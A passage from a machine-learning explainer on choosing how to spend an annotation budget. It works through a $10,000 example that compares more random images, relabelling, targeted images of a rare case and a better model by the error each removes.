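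*What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection* (2026) describes a test for redundancy on thermal video of small drones. One training set had 2,756 labelled frames from 65 videos. Three others had almost the same number of frames from 7, 8 and 11 videos. The choice of videos substantially affected the results. If a team runs this test and finds no difference, its videos probably resemble one another, and it needs recordings from somewhere else.

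More than one cause can apply at once. For example, noisy training labels and a network that is too small both leave many training images misclassified, so a team should run both tests before it switches to a bigger network. In the relabelling test, only the part of the gap that comes from random errors will shrink as the dataset grows.

### Comparing gains per dollar

Once a team knows what limits its model, it can compare remedies by how much accuracy each adds per dollar. *How to Purchase Labels?* (2025) describes a rule that ranks individual labels by estimated gain divided by price. A team can use the same rule to rank whole types of spending.

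Suppose a team has $10,000 to spend on a classifier trained on 100,000 labelled images. Its error is 15%, of which 10 points are reducible and fall as images are added, with c = 0.3. A random 10% of the labels are wrong. One rare situation makes up 5% of the images the classifier sees in use but appears in only 1,000 training images, and the error on it is 40%. The second row uses the earlier formula for random label errors.

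| Option | What $10,000 buys | Points of error removed |
|---|---|---|
| More random images | 10,000 images at $1 | 0.28 |
| Relabelling | 33,000 labels rechecked at 30 cents | 0.47 |
| Targeted images | 2,000 images of the rare situation at $5 | 0.56 |
| A better model | Two weeks of an engineer's time and computing | 1.0, from a trial run |

The better model ranks first here, and targeted images rank second. But the ranking changes as the team spends, because the value of a label depends on which labels the team already has. A second $10,000 spent on the rare situation would remove only 0.20 points, so the team should switch to relabelling, where a second $10,000 would still remove about 0.4. The order could easily be different from the start if the price per image were different. For instance, if images of the rare situation cost $26 each, $10,000 would buy fewer than 400 of them and remove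 about 0.18 points, less than random images would.

The team has to estimate the gains from small trials, which may be too small to detect them. On the Mount Fuji webcam images, accuracy varied by about 0.2 points between training runs on the full set. If the team trains five models with the extra 10,000 random images and five without, the uncertainty in the difference is about 0.13 points, almost half the expected gain. It is easier to train on half of the existing images, measure the drop in accuracy of about 2.3 points, and use the fitted curve to estimate what the next 10,000 would add. The gain from targeted images is easier to detect if the team measures error only on the rare situation, where it would fall by 11 points.

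The team also has to decide how much accuracy is worth. If removing one point of error is worth $30,000, spending $10,000 on random images returns only about $8,500, so the team should stop annotating them now. The other three options are worth more than they cost, and the team should keep paying for them. If a point is worth only $15,000, the team should pay for the better model and then stop annotating altogether.
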